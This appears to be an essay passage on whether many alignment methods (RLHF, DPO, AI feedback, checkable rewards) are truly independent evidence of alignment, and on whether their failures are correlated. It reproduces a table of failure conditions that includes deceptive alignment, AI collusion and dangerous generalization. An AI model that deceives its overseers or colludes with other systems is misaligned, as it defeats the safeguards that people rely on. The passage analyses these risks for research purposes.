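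Mechanisms still matter even if many of them can produce aligned behaviour. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, make this point with chess, which people can play with carved pieces, coconuts or a computer program. An observer who doesn't know the rules can still learn from the pieces, because a row of identical shapes suggests that they all move alike. So the details of one realisation can reveal the function that all of them share.

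Multiple realisation would also have a drawback. Colin Klein observes that few discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass. Similarly, if aligned networks work in several ways, a warning sign that researchers find inside one may be absent from another. Evidence for many realisations would therefore suggest that aligned behaviour is easier to reach but harder to check with a single tool.

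### Many recipes or many independent routes

Equivalent objectives share an optimum, which helps to explain why many recipes work and why a developer who cannot afford PPO can expect reasonable results from DPO. But the shared optimum also makes the recipes less independent than they seem. Their success is therefore weaker evidence that independent routes lead to aligned behaviour, and that a new approach would probably reach it as well.

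Simple arithmetic shows how much independence matters. Suppose aligned behaviour is either easy or hard to reach, and an approach succeeds 80% of the time if it is easy and 20% if it is hard. One success multiplies the odds in favour of "easy" by four. Five independent successes multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. Now suppose each later method has some chance of inheriting the first method's result, and otherwise succeeds or fails independently.

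| Chance of inheriting the result | Effect of five successes on the odds |
|---|---|
| 0% | × 1,024 |
| 50% | × 20 |
| 90% | × 5.2 |
| 100% | × 4 |

The argument does not need the methods to be exactly equivalent, because partial dependence removes most of the extra support. Selective publication would reduce the support further. If researchers publish mainly the losses that work, we should expect a long list of successful losses even if most attempts fail.

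Philosophers of science study this kind of reasoning under the name "robustness". *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes a long tradition of using several means to "triangulate" on one result. *Seeing Things*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a summary of the core argument from one of its critics, Robert Hudson. In his summary, if two different physical processes lead to the same observation, the observation is unlikely to be an artefact of either one, because both would have to create the same artefact.

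Preference methods can easily share an artefact, because researchers often apply them to the same starting model, use the same comparisons, and test the trained models with the same judge. If the judge prefers long answers, every method that lengthens answers will seem to succeed. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* states the general rule that agreement between theoretical models adds nothing when the result comes from a false assumption they share. The equivalence theorems are open to the same problem. Many assume that every policy is available, so their agreement is no evidence about networks that can represent only some policies.

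Visible differences between methods do not guarantee independence either. People often confuse evidence that relies on different materials, assumptions or theories with evidence that is probabilistically independent. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* argues that relying on different materials, assumptions or theories is not enough to justify a robustness argument. For example, PPO and SimPO use very different formulas, but both can reward a false statement if the people who compared the responses missed the error.

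Some critics doubt that theoretical models can ever be independent enough. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one well-known defence of robustness requires a kind of probabilistic independence that is not feasible. Jonah Schupbach proposes a less demanding standard, under which a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation for the agreement so far. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of this standard for theoretical models. But the standard is easier to apply to training runs, where researchers can change one ingredient and observe the result.

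Replacing DPO's loss with IPO's rules out little by Schupbach's standard. If both succeed, the success did not depend on the logistic function, but few people would have suspected that it did. More plausible rival explanations are that the pretrained model already contained most of the good behaviour, that one set of raters gave unusually clear judgements, or that the judge was lenient. Testing these requires a different pretrained model, a different source of reward and a different judge.

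### One formula, different rewards

The theorem about RLHF and DPO compares two methods that learn from the same preferences, so it does not cover a change in where the preferences come from. Developers can ask people to compare responses, or have another AI system compare them using written principles (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). For some tasks, they can also use a program that checks the answer. All three kinds of feedback can supply the reward r in the formula for the optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, but the resulting policies may have little in common.

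Suppose a student asks a model to check a proof that contains an error. The reference policy is equally likely to correct the student bluntly, correct them kindly or praise the proof. The raters value kindness and miss the error. The AI evaluator applies principles that favour both honesty and kindness, and the program checks only whether the verdict on the proof is right. The table gives the rewards and, in brackets, the probabilities under the optimal policy at β = 0.5.

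| Source of reward | Blunt correction | Kind correction | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0 (6%) | 1 (47%) | 1 (47%) |
| AI evaluator | 1 (12%) | 2 (87%) | 0 (2%) |
| Checking program | 1 (47%) | 1 (47%) | 0 (6%) |

Each of these policies is the exact optimum of the same objective, with the same reference policy and β. They are equivalent only in that one formula covers them all, and almost any policy fits that formula for some reward. The equivalence theorems therefore give no reason to treat success with human labels, AI feedback and checkable rewards as a single success. In the NVIDIA experiments, changing the reward source also mattered much more than changing the loss.

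This objection limits the argument considerably. The discount still applies to ten losses trained on one set of comparisons, but not to methods that learn from different kinds of feedback. Those kinds of feedback may not be independent, however. Dung and Mai note that AI feedback still relies on principles written by people, and that it can work even when the evaluator and the model in training began as the same network. An evaluator that learned from human text may also have picked up human blind spots. A checking program can't be flattered, but it tests only the property it was written to test. A model's success at mathematics after training with such a program is little evidence of its honesty in conversation.

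### Shared failures

Engineers sometimes try to make critical software safer by having separate teams write different versions of the same program, hoping that the versions will not fail together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that they do tend to fail together, and that this result held across experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so independent developers make similar mistakes. Alignment methods could fail together for the same reason without being equivalent. For example, a human rater and an AI evaluator may both miss a subtle error in a long answer.

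Dung and Mai ask how far this is true of alignment techniques. They are concerned with defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can work when another fails. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together in 10% of cases. Partial overlap can be nearly as serious, because if 1% of cases defeat every technique, adding more techniques of the same kind can never bring the failure rate below 1%.

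They examine seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The table shows their verdicts on five of the techniques. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly.

| Might this cause failure? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
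|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceptive alignment appears early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging a task is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
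| Good behaviour in training generalizes dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human and AI feedback differ in only one row, because with human raters the model has no second AI system to collude with. The columns for AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are identical. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

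This is a serious reply to the scope objection because it suggests that changing the source of reward may leave most of the same weaknesses. But Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and their table contains judgements, not measured failure rates. Some of those judgements also assume the similarity in question. For example, they infer that AI feedback allows narrow training to cause broad misbehaviour, partly on the grounds that it gives similar signals to human feedback and changes the model through the same kind of algorithm. They are also inconsistent about a sixth technique, iterated amplification, which they mark as free of deception and collusion in the table but warn could lead to both in the text.

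Checkable rewards are not among the seven techniques. By the same reasoning, if a program can reliably check the answer, they would avoid the problem of judging it, but a model could still learn to behave well only in the situations that the program tests. They might therefore be more independent of human labels than AI feedback, though for a narrower range of behaviour.

Two techniques with the same weakness can fail on different requests. Raters might overlook an error in a long computer program, while an AI evaluator overlooks an insult in an unfamiliar dialect. In the experiment by Janiak and colleagues, the KTO model complied with 34.3% of the unfamiliar requests in one collection and the ORPO model with 45.8%. If those failures were independent, both models would comply with about 15.7% of the requests. But the averages are compatible with any overlap from zero to 34.3%, so we would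 need the results for individual requests to know whether the two methods fail together.

### Agreement that needs an experiment

The success of many methods is hard to use as evidence for multiple realisability. If two methods remain equivalent in real training, we can predict that they will agree, but their agreement counts as little more than one success. If they do not, their agreement could count for more, but no theorem guarantees it, so someone has to show by experiment that both methods produce aligned behaviour.

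Existing experiments show such agreement mainly on material close to the training data. PPO and DPO also gave similar results on one of the unfamiliar datasets that Janiak and colleagues used. This is some evidence that different training procedures can produce similar behaviour, but both procedures started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same mixture of data, which may explain the agreement. A stronger test would start from separately pretrained models, use different sources of reward, and compare which unfamiliar requests each model gets wrong. If the models still agreed, researchers would have to look inside the networks to find out whether they shared one mechanism or produced the same behaviour through different mechanisms.
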